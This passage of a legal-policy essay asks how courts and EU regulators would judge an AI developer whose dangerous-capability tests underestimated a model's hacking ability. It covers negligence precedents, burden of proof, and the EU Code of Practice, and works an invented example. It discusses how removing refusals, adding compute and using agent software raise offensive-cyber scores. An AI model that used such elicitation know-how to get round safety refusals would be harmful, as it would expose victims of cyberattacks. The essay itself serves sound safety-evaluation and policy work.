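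*Roe* is more forgiving about published research than European product liability law, which would probably have treated the American publications as accessible. A developer that missed one university paper would therefore prefer to be judged under *Roe*. The rest of the reasoning would be harder for the developer to rely on. Dr Graham had no reason to suspect the kind of failure that occurred, whereas AI developers know that weak elicitation produces low scores, even if they don't know which technique will expose the problem next.

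### When new knowledge becomes a duty

The usual English test comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), about a factory worker who died of a cancer caused by mineral oil. Under Mr Justice Swanwick's summary, quoted by the UK Supreme Court in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), an employer may follow a general practice that has worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the usual precautions.

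In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), Mr Justice Mustill had to decide from what date employers were negligent in failing to protect shipyard workers from noise. The noise had damaged workers' hearing over several decades, and for much of that time employers everywhere had treated deafness as part of the job. The date would determine how much of the damage the employers had to pay for. Mustill rejected 1951 as too early, although an effective earplug had reached Britain almost unnoticed that year, and 1973 as too late. He chose 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published *Noise and the Worker*. After that, he said, employers had no excuse for ignorance, and they could already buy reasonably effective ear protection.

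Mustill admitted that nobody could fix the date accurately. A reasonable employer would have needed time to notice the problem, find a solution, weigh it up, buy the equipment, persuade the workforce and try it out. He also warned that the documents lawyers collect for a trial were once part of a "flood of print" on every aspect of industrial life, and that a conscientious employer could easily have missed the one that later proved important.

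The EU Code is a reasonable candidate for AI's equivalent of the 1963 booklet, though no single document fills that role. In July 2025 it warned developers about under-elicitation and listed ways to reduce it, all of which were already in use. A court that followed Mustill would probably accept few excuses after that date for ignoring the problem altogether. It would be less willing to blame a developer for missing a technique that had appeared in one preprint the month before its test.

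### Official guidance and better-informed companies

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971. For 18 years the noise there was around 85 decibels, and it slightly damaged her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, but warned that this would not remove all risk because some people's ears are more sensitive than others'. From 1976, employers could use a British Standard to estimate how many workers would lose some hearing from noise below the limit.

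The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could rely on the 90-decibel limit until the late 1980s. Officials then consulted on new European rules, and he allowed employers about two years to act, so liability began in 1990. He awarded Mrs Baker nothing. The Court of Appeal thought the Factories Act 1961 required ear protection from January 1978 and awarded her two-thirds of £5,000. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports. Five of the nine judges who heard the case across the three courts would have found for Mrs Baker, and Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* calls the case difficult and close run.

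Lord Dyson, in the majority, did not think official guidance always protects a company that follows it. It might not if heavy lobbying had weakened the guidance, if everyone in the industry had grown used to the danger, or if the guidance had fallen behind the science. He found none of these problems with the 1972 code. An AI developer that relied on official testing guidance would have to show the same, and would find it hardest to show that the guidance had kept up with the science, because testing methods change within months.

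Lord Kerr, who dissented, thought the employers had taken too much reassurance from the code. Its text described it as a "blueprint for action", and he thought it had made clear to them that an unknown number of their workers would be harmed. An engineer testified that he had advised companies on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable harm. Lord Kerr thought the employers should have asked about the harm. The same criticism would apply to a developer that asked its consultants whether its tests satisfied the EU Code but never asked what the model could do.

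The judges also disagreed about companies that knew more than others. Two larger groups, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by early 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers. The trial judge held them liable from 1985, five years before everyone else, though he admitted that it was unattractive to treat companies with safety departments worse than ignorant ones. Lord Mance objected that these companies had merely taken a known risk more seriously, and he would have set an earlier date for them only if their extra effort had produced new knowledge. Lord Dyson and Lord Saville disagreed, and the earlier date stood.

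A laboratory that measured 80 successes with a secret method would lose on either view, because its measurement is new knowledge. The two views differ on a laboratory that has read the same papers as its rivals and concluded that single attempts are inadequate. Under Lord Dyson's approach, an internal memo saying so could make an earlier date apply to that laboratory. This might discourage staff from writing such memos, but the other view would let a company ignore a danger it had recognised.

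The time allowed to put a precaution into practice would need to be much shorter for AI. The trial judge's two years is longer than most models last, and even the six to nine months that the Court of Appeal preferred is a long time for AI. A developer might reasonably need several weeks to adapt a new technique to its own model, but it needs almost no time if it already uses the technique for its launch scores.

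### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Denning's instruction is hard to follow because of what psychologists call hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects findings of negligence. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or debris jammed under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence presented as a trial, held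 after the city had declined to hire anyone and a flood had damaged a bakery.

Only 24% of the first group would have hired the operator. Among those who knew about the flood, 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring one, even though the judge had told them to consider only what the city knew when it made its decision. The judge also warned a third group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but 56.0% still found the city liable.

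The groups were small, and the participants were students who decided alone, without discussing the case as a jury would. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, may also encourage people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that the first group may have been the one that was wrong, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. That is a real possibility for AI testing, where developers have a motive to think a disaster unlikely. But the evidence in the experiment gave the city a fair defence, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge.

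Rachlinski and two colleagues later found hindsight bias among American federal magistrate judges too, but in another of their studies, judges ruling on police searches largely resisted it.

Earlier experimenters urged people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers and warned them about the bias, but none of these worked. Asking people to give reasons why other outcomes might have happened reduced the bias but did not remove it. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instruction failed because participants only had to think about alternatives. They suggest a verdict form on which jurors would write alternatives down, but they did not test it. Hiding the outcome from the people who judge the precaution should work best, but this is hardly practical at a trial held because of an accident.

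A regulator could more easily avoid judging the tests with hindsight. Under the Code, a signatory normally gives the AI Office its Model Report, which describes the tests and their results, by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office recorded its opinion of the testing then, a later court would have an opinion formed before the attack. After an incident, the Office could also give outside experts the test records of several models, without saying which one was involved, and ask whether each developer had done enough.

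### The same models, tested again

Developers can expect later testers to get better results, sometimes very quickly. In April 2024, Meta's researchers published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that included exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Two months later, in *Project Naptime*, Google's Project Zero security team gave GPT-4 Turbo a debugger, a code browser, room to reason and up to 20 attempts at the same tests. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming tasks, varied about tenfold depending on the software built around the model. In late 2025, the start-up Poetiq put Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that made it check and revise its answers to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which raised the cost per puzzle from about 81 cents to about $31.

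| Model and test | First result | Later result | Time between | Was the better method public at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 0.05 out of 1, the best of any model tested | 1.00 | About two months | The main ideas were, but not Project Zero's system |
| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | A few months | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | About three weeks | Similar programs were, but not Poetiq's |

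These scores show why publication dates alone may not settle a case. Repeated attempts and tools were already familiar in April 2024, so a developer that used neither in a hacking test would have been careless even then. Blaming a developer for not building Project Zero's particular system before Project Zero did would be much harsher. The scores don't show how often developers' own danger tests miss something, because the benchmarks were public and nobody had used the first scores to certify a model as safe.

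In *Baker*, Lord Kerr thought a court could use present knowledge to decide whether a workplace had been unsafe, but had to use the knowledge of the time to decide what the employer could reasonably have done about it. The majority disagreed on the first point, because they thought safety should also be judged by the standards of the time. Lord Kerr's distinction seems sound for AI tests. A retest can prove that the model was able to hack in January, but a court would need evidence from January to decide whether the developer should have found out.

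### How the Code moves the date

A signatory to the EU Code cannot rely on its original test indefinitely. Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires it to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Examples in the measure include serious incidents or near misses, new tools, more computing time per answer, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". Measure 1.2 then requires a new full risk assessment with corresponding elicitation, except that the signatory need not repeat the parts that are still appropriate.

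The result under the Code is therefore the same as under the international approach to diligence. If the university method appeared in June, it would not make the January test careless, but failing to retest the model would be a new breach.

The signatory should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds, which is a vague deadline. A developer should not be able to avoid it by deliberately leaving the research unread, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires continuous risk assessment and monitoring after release. If the developer itself changes the model, it must complete the update before it puts the change on the market.

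Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. One exception applies if the model's capabilities "have not changed" since the last report. A developer could argue that this exception covers a new prompting method that only reveals what the model could already do. That may be right about the six-month schedule, but the developer would still have a separate duty to respond to better evaluation methods.

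Two other provisions make it harder for a developer to argue that it could not have foreseen later advances. The developer must state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail. It could name a specific trigger, such as any published technique that raises the hacking score above 50. The safety margin must also allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. A developer could still say that it had not foreseen the June method, but it could not say that it had expected no better methods.

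A bad result on an old model can affect newer ones. The Code relaxes some duties for a model judged "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, based partly on scores from light-weight benchmarks. If a retest shows that the reference model was more dangerous than its developer believed, it may no longer qualify as a reference model. The developer then has six months to find another suitable one or complete the assessments it had skipped.

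### Records that would help a court

To judge the January test fairly, a court would need to know what the testers did and what they could have done. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers what they did reasonably well. The Model Report must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities and what resources the testers had. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Each update to the report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

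The evidence of why testers made their choices is less secure. The Code does not clearly apply the ten-year period to signatories' key decisions or to their justifications for choosing a method. It also lets signatories wait to compile these records until the AI Office asks, which may be after something has gone wrong. Staff who write an explanation after an attack may be influenced by hindsight, just as those judging the test may be.

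A dated log kept during the testing would be much better evidence. It could record when the testers found each technique they considered, whether they tried it on a few tasks, what happened, and why they used or rejected it. A court could also see from the log how many other techniques appeared that month, which would address Mustill's worry about the flood of print. The developer could send a copy to an outside body at release, so that nobody could suspect it of rewriting the log later.

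The developer should also keep the model, the test software and the tools. An expert could then rerun the January test with January's methods and measure how much each omitted technique would have added. The Code does not require this, and its security rules assume that developers may eventually delete a model's parameters.

Evidence about other people's methods is easier to find for published work, because preprints and code repositories usually carry dates. Archived versions of a public register would also help, if the AI Office created one. For unpublished methods, the best source may be the Model Reports that all signatories send the AI Office, which are dated records of how each company tested its models. These contain trade secrets, so the Office might have to summarise them for a court. They would show what companies were doing that month, but research outside the companies may have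 been more advanced.

Even with good records, a lawyer who knows which technique worked will search for that technique and find it. A court could reduce this problem by asking an independent expert to list the most promising elicitation methods available on a given date, without telling the expert which one later exposed the model's capability. The developer should probably have tried the university method if it came near the top of that list. If it came fortieth, the failure to use it would look much more like Dr Graham's failure to dye the phenol.

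## Who must prove that testing was good enough

If a court is unsure whether a developer tested well enough, the side with the burden of proof (the duty to convince the court on a disputed point) loses. This can happen even when the court has complete records of the test, and it is more likely under open-ended standards. If a law required ten attempts per task, a judge could usually settle the matter by checking the test log, whichever side had the burden. Under a standard such as "state of the art", one expert may defend ten attempts while another insists on fifty, and the judge may find them equally persuasive.

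The burden of proof helped decide some of the earlier cases. Mildred Valentine lost her implant case partly because nobody could say what longer tests would have shown. In the Bulgarian hacking case, a court in Sofia dismissed the claim partly because the victim had not proved that the security was poor. The EU's Court of Justice later put the burden of proof on the tax agency.

| Area of law | What the complaining side must prove | What the accused side must prove |
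|---|---|---|
| European product liability | Damage, defect and the link between them | That no accessible knowledge could have revealed the defect |
| American product liability | Usually also what a proper test would have shown | In New Jersey, that information about the danger was not reasonably available |
| Data security | Damage and its link to the breach of the GDPR | That its security was appropriate |
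| Efforts clauses in contracts | A lack of diligence | In *Bloor*, that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster |
| British safety law | That people were exposed to a real risk | That doing more was not reasonably practicable |
| Promises under SB 53 | A broken framework or a misleading statement | Probably good faith and reasonableness, if it relies on that exception |
| International law | A lack of diligence | Usually nothing, though it should help to produce evidence |
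| EU AI Act | An intentional or negligent breach, before any fine | If it follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard, that its own methods comply |

Most of these areas split the burden of proof, so the outcome can depend on which point is in doubt. In a European product case, the victim must prove that the model was defective, while the developer must prove that no known method would have revealed the defect. If the evidence on either point is evenly balanced, the side that had to prove it loses on that point.

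### Section 40 and the dumper truck

Under Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), an accused company must prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. It only has to show that this is more likely than not.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered the burden of proof in *R v Chargot* (2008). In January 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck up a ramp when it overturned and buried him under its load. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, he was not wearing a seat belt, and nobody had trained him or assessed the risks. SHP's *Lords’ ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008) reports fines of £75,000 for his employer, £100,000 for a second company and £75,000 for a director of both. The defendants' lawyer argued that the presumption of innocence required prosecutors to identify exactly what the companies had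 done wrong.

The Lords disagreed. Lord Hope reasoned that the Act's general duties require a result, namely that work does not expose people to risk. Prosecutors need to prove only that the company did not achieve that result, and an injury at work will normally be enough to prove this. The company must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), whether the prosecution could continue depended on what prosecutors had to prove. A nine-year-old boy reached through a gap beside an electric gate and pressed the exit button, and the opening gate crushed him. An industry witness called the button's position common practice, and no standard prohibited it. The trial judge stopped the case against the company that had installed the gate's electrical parts because he thought prosecutors had to prove that the risk was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal ordered the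 case to resume because the boy's death and his ability to reach the button were enough to require an answer from the company.

The main justification for placing this burden on the defendant comes from *R v Davies*, in which a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor. The Court of Appeal's later decision in *R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021) summarises the reasoning. People who choose to run a regulated business accept its controls, and they know the facts of their own work. If prosecutors had to disprove the company's defence, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought the company should have done. Prosecutors might also fail in the most complicated cases, where only the defendant has the relevant expertise. This last reason applies well to elicitation, because a few laboratories have much of the expertise.

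The 2021 case concerned a care home company charged after a resident died from scalding bath water. The company's lawyer objected that section 40 lets a jury convict while it still has a reasonable doubt. He added that the safety regulator has ample powers to investigate, and that both sides usually call experts on what was practicable. The court held that *Chargot* bound it, so it did not answer these arguments in detail. They would have some force against a similar rule in favour of the European Commission, which can demand access to the model, but much less against a rule that helps an injured person, who has no such power.

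Lord Hope also set limits. The risk must be more than trivial or fanciful, and if nobody has been injured, prosecutors must identify and prove the company's failings. They must do the same under the sections of the Act that require particular measures. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act resembles those sections, because it requires an evaluation of a certain quality and does not guarantee that the model is safe. So even if the AI Act had an equivalent of section 40, the Commission would probably still have to explain what was wrong with the developer's test.

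### Inside and outside the Code

As the AI Act stands, the Commission may fine a provider only when it "finds" an intentional or negligent breach (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine (European Commission, *Article 101*).

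A company that has not signed the Code is in a weaker position because it must show that its own methods comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A non-signatory that allowed its model one attempt per task would have to explain why this was as good as the elicitation the Code describes.

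It is less clear what happens if the explanation is merely unconvincing. The Act says these providers "shall demonstrate" compliance, so a company that offered no explanation might be in breach for that reason alone. If it offered a respectable one, the Commission would probably have to prove that the testing was inadequate before fining the company.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the new directive

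According to CMS, many respondents to the consultation before the EU's new product liability directive saw the injured person's burden of proof as an obstacle. The European Parliament and Council kept the burden but eased it in Articles 9 and 10.

Suppose the family of the patient who died after the attack on the hospital sues the developer. Under Article 9, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. According to the directive's recitals, this can include new documents compiled from existing material. A court could therefore order the developer to compile a table of every hacking run, even if the testers had never made one. The court should not allow a general search through the developer's files, and it can protect trade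 secrets by limiting who sees the documents or attends the hearing.

Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the model was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The model breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The presumption applies when a product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements, whereas Article 55 regulates what the provider does. The family might argue that poor testing under Article 55 puts the model in breach of those requirements, but a court could reasonably decide that poor testing alone does not make the model a non-compliant product.

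Article 10(4) is likely to matter more. It applies if, despite the disclosure, technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult for the family to prove the defect or the causal link. The family then has to show only that the disputed point is likely, and the court must presume it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity. The family would have to argue that the difficulty exists, but would not have to prove it or explain how the model works.

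This would help most with causation, which may be the hardest step in an American case. If records suggested that the criminal had probably used this model, the developer might have to prove that another company's model was responsible. According to the recitals, this does not reverse the burden of proof, because the claimant must still show a likelihood. The recitals also note that national courts often require a high degree of probability, but Irish civil courts already require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so the change there may be small.

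None of these presumptions directly concerns the quality of testing. Quality becomes important when the developer pleads the development risks defence, which the developer has to prove. Its best evidence would be a record of thorough tests that used every accessible method and found no defect.

Victims who sue for negligence get no comparable help from EU law. The complexity and opacity of AI may make it difficult or prohibitively expensive to prove who was at fault, according to a Council of the European Union paper (2024) on a proposed AI liability directive. The directive was meant to help these victims, but the Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

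### What the Code makes developers write down

A disclosure order is of little use if the developer kept no records. Under Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a Model Report must describe the elicitation and compare scores across model versions and test settings. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so a report that covered only the safeguarded version would be visibly incomplete.

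The samples from each evaluation must be random, so a developer cannot choose its best runs, but the minimum of five is likely to reveal only common faults. If a software bug ruined 30% of the runs, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of the five samples would show it. If the bug ruined 5%, the chance falls to about 23%, and the AI Office would need about 50 samples for a chance above 90%. The Office should ask for more samples whenever a low score decides whether a model needs strict safeguards.

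Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of justifications, so a signatory must be ready to explain its choice of method before the AI Office has proved anything. This does not formally move the burden of proof. The records are for the AI Office and the public gets at most a summary, so the patient's family would have to obtain the records from the developer through Article 9.

The Code's ten-year retention period for descriptions of evaluations roughly matches the time the European Commission has to impose a fine. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can do so within five years of the conduct. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

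### What a claimant could show from outside

The family has to make its claim plausible before it can get any records. It could start with the developer's launch scores and published safety results, but companies do not always publish everything. California, for example, alleges that OpenAI did not publish everything about its testing incidents. Showing that the developer put much more effort into the launch scores than into the hacking test might be enough.

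Independent evaluators can provide better evidence. For most models, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The family has no right to this access, but it can use what the evaluators publish.

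The family's expert could also test the public model through an ordinary account. The model might refuse the hacking tasks, and the developer might close the account. The expert could not train the refusals away unless the developer had published the model's weights. A low score would therefore prove very little, but a high score would be strong evidence because the model had achieved it with its safeguards on.

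Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes two older Court of Justice rulings that would help the family use such results. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court held that a device could count as defective because its product group had an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the individual device was faulty. Copies of a model version normally have the same weights, so proof about one copy should usually cover the copy the criminal used. In a 2017 vaccine case, the Court allowed national courts to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. Matching results from several independent testers could count as such evidence.

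### Whether a re-test is evidence about the original version

The developer can reply that the outsiders tested a different model. It may have trained the model further between the January test and the March release, and updated it again since. The training data for later versions may also include published solutions to the test tasks.

An expert can check this by repeating the original test before trying a better one. With 100 tasks and a 15% chance of success on each, two single-attempt runs of the same model would usually differ by no more than about ten successes. If the expert gets 17 successes with one attempt per task and 80 with ten, it is quite likely that the January version could also have reached about 80. If the expert gets 40 successes with one attempt, the model or the test conditions have probably changed. A matching score is not conclusive, because further training might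 have made the model better at varying its approach between attempts without improving its first try. The comparison of versions in the Model Report could help show whether this happened.

How much this matters depends on the claim. In a product liability case, the defect has to be in the version that caused the damage, so a re-test of that version is direct evidence. In a case about whether the developer tested properly, the January version matters more. But a developer that argues the model changed too much before release for the re-test to be relevant weakens its own position, because its January test would then also be poor evidence about the model it released.

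The Commission can avoid many of these problems. The implementing regulation lets it request the model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what its testers are doing. The developer can challenge a bad re-test, because it has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and its outside experts can examine most of the evidence.

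Even the Commission cannot test a version that no longer exists. A private claimant has the same problem, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the developer deleted the January version before anyone sued, the court probably could not presume a defect based on the developer's failure to disclose that version. National rules on destroying evidence might help the claimant, but they vary.

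### Whether records discourage candid criticism

If an engineer writes that one attempt per task is far too few, that statement may become the claimant's best evidence. Managers who fear this may tell staff to raise doubts only in conversation. They may also send criticism through the company's lawyers, since the directive protects legally privileged communications. The people who design the next test might then never see the criticism.

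Parts of the existing rules address this worry. The Code treats open challenge of risk decisions, and internal reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, as signs of a healthy culture. It also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because its maker later released a better version or an update, so a developer can improve its safeguards without conceding that the old ones were defective. A court could still read a critical memo as evidence that the developer knew its test was weak.

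A better reply is that keeping no records is risky for a company that has to prove it did enough. Under a rule like section 40, a developer without records would probably lose. A memo objecting to testing with only one attempt per task would help the developer if the testers had responded by trying ten attempts on a sample of tasks and recording why they then kept or changed the method. If nobody had answered the memo, it would damage the developer's case, but the criticism would be deserved.

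This reply is weaker where the injured person bears the burden of proof, as in most American negligence cases. A developer there may gain from having no candid memos, because the claimant then has less evidence. Regulators could reduce the incentive to avoid writing them if, when setting a penalty, they treated a recorded objection as a sign of care where the developer had investigated it, but they could not promise that a jury would do the same.

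## One disputed test judged by each standard

The following case is invented. In January 2027 a large developer gives its new model 100 difficult hacking tasks. It allows one attempt at each, with a small computing budget, and the model solves 12. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards at 25, so it releases the model in February without them. In July an outside team gets the same model to solve 41 of the same tasks. Four improvements account for the 29 extra tasks:

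- Removing the model's refusals adds 9.
- More attempts and computing time, costing €60,000, add 8.
- New agent software, which helps a model plan, use tools and check its work, adds 7. Researchers published it in March, two months after the first test.
- A training method known only inside a rival company adds 5. The rival applied it for the outside team without revealing how it works.

If the gains are additive, the model would solve 21 tasks without refusals, which is still below the threshold. The extra attempts and computing time would raise the total to 29, which is above it.

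A leading model would score as low as 12 only on a hard set of tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrower hacking suite within 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

### What each standard would require

The table shows whether a court or regulator applying each standard would fault the developer for leaving out an improvement. "From March" means the developer was not at fault for the January test but should have tested again. The two product liability standards matter only if the model later injures someone.

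| Standard | Removing refusals (9 tasks) | More attempts and computing time (8) | March agent software (7) | Rival's secret method (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accessible science | Yes | Yes, whatever the cost | From March | Probably not |
| Expert knowledge | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, once experts accept it | No |
| Recognised practice | Yes | More than one attempt, but perhaps not the full €60,000 | Once guidance recommends it | No |
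| Comparable effort | Yes | Yes | Only if the promise to test continues after release | No |
| Disproportionate cost | Yes | Almost certainly | From March, if a new test is cheap enough | No |
| The developer's own promise | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised | No |
| Evolving diligence | Yes | Yes | From March | No |
| The EU Code | Yes | Yes, at least as much as the relevant attackers could manage | From March | Probably not |

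Under every standard except one that holds the developer only to its own promise, the developer should have fixed the test's known faults by dealing with the refusals and allowing more than one attempt. The standards differ on how much it was required to spend and how soon it had to use the March software. Removing refusals gives a score of only 21, so whether the developer should have added the safeguards before release depends largely on how much it was required to spend.

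### Refusals that lower the score

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to give its testers computing power, engineers who can find refusals, past test results and, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the Code accepts a relevant PhD or three years' relevant work as evidence. With these resources, the developer should have found the nine tasks, either by reading the transcripts or by testing a version that does not refuse.

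Leading developers already test this way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that developers often test a model before they apply safeguards, after they apply them, and again close to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses the version without safeguards to show the model's underlying abilities. OpenAI (2026) confirms that it lowers the safeguards in some hacking tests of its models for the same reason. A developer that left the refusals in would therefore fall short of both recognised practice and the effort of comparable firms.

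Nine tasks is a modest figure for the effect of refusals. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models whose weights are not public. Five of them refused every request it classed as risky, along with 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests, as the invented model does. The Next Web reports that the version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for security work completed 95.0% of a set of sensitive hacking requests, while the general version with its standard safeguards completed 1.5%.

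A total score can hide this problem, because a refused task may count as a failed one. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers had to decide whether to score the model's refusals as failures.

The developer's best reply is that a score of 21 would not have triggered the safeguards either. That argument could help in an American product case such as Mildred Valentine's, but not under the Srebrenica judgment, where failing to try was itself the breach.

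The reply is also weak under the Code, which requires a safety margin for under-elicitation. A score of 21 out of 100 is consistent with a true success rate of about 14% to 30% on tasks of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should base threshold decisions about hacking on several evaluations, but this developer relied on one.

### How much computing time to buy

Published results make the eight extra tasks plausible. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. It warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), analysed ten models on 71 hacking tasks, with five runs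 per task. All ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

But *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that the benefit of extra computing time on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, was real but "far from uniform" across models. On the same benchmark, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought one model almost no gain. This does not rule out gains at 50 million, but it does show that a developer cannot know in advance whether extra computing time will reveal anything.

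The €60,000 looks generous for 100 tasks. AISI put the average cost of a run of up to 50 million tokens at about $10, and the maximum at less than $60. If we treat a euro as equal to a dollar, €600 per task would pay for about 60 average runs or ten of the most expensive. The latest models may need more, since AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that they scored higher with budgets above 100 million tokens.

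Most of the standards would require the developer to spend this money. European product liability law makes no allowance for cost, and an American court would probably find the extra runs feasible and proportionate to the danger. The sum is tiny compared with the losses Falstaff had to accept under its best-efforts promise. With the harm figures from the earlier cost calculation and a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to pay for the extra runs if their chance of revealing a missed ability was above one in 2,500.

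The result is least certain under the standard of recognised practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes published hacking tests with flexible token limits, and tests related to chemical and biological weapons with results from five attempts per task. A single attempt with a small budget falls below that practice. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that elicitation methods are not standardised, so a regulator could not easily point to guidance that required the full €60,000.

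The developer might not have needed to spend the full €60,000 to cross the threshold. According to AISI, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. Suppose the €60,000 bought 256 times the original computing budget, which is eight doublings, and each doubling added one task. Once the developer had removed the refusals, four doublings would have raised the score from 21 to 25 for about €3,500 more. A regulator that relied on recognised practice could then find the developer at fault without deciding whether the developer should have spent the rest.

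Under the Code, the developer must at least match the attackers in its risk scenario. A scenario about a lone amateur would not excuse the small budget, even if the developer argued that an amateur could not spend €60,000. That sum is the cost of trying all 100 tasks. AISI and Irregular, a security company that worked with it, also measure the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With 29 successes, each costs about €2,100, which many amateurs could afford.

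Deciding when the developer may stop is harder. AISI treats a score that is still rising as a lower bound on the model's ability, and is working on "minimum informative budgets" that would show when more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. But if testers could stop only when the score levelled off, they might have had to continue beyond 50 million tokens for every model that McFadyen and colleagues analysed. A developer with a low score would still need some limit based on cost. This developer could have stopped at 25 million tokens, once the stronger safeguards were due.

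### Agent software published in March

Only the group that wrote the new software could have used it in January, so the developer was not at fault for leaving it out of the first test. The developer might have been careless if it had given the model no agent software at all, because the real re-tests described earlier show that the basic ideas behind such software were familiar by 2024.

The software probably becomes relevant from March under the new European product liability directive, the Code's rule on updates and the seabed ruling on evolving diligence. Under the Code's rule on matching expected tools, the developer also could not ignore the software once it knew customers were using that software with similar models. A developer subject to British safety law would have to try the software unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, and a trial on 20 tasks would cost little.

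The other standards would reach the same point later, if at all. A data protection regulator would probably wait until an official body recommended the software. In California, the developer could argue that one publication was not yet generally recognised knowledge. A contractual promise to test the model before release would have ended in February.

The value of a new test depends on whether the developer also corrects its earlier mistakes. If it added the March software but kept the refusals and the small budget, the model would solve 19 tasks and still fall below the threshold. If it had already removed the refusals, adding the software would raise the score from 21 to 28. Even a developer that did not have to spend the €60,000 would then have to add the safeguards in the spring. The dispute over spending would matter mainly for attacks before the developer could reasonably have finished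 the new test.

The release date matters too. If the developer had waited until April, the software would have been public for a month before the model went on sale. European product liability law would count it even under the old directive, and the Code would require the developer to consider it before release. The developer could ask for a few weeks to adapt the software to its model, but could not rely on the January score alone.

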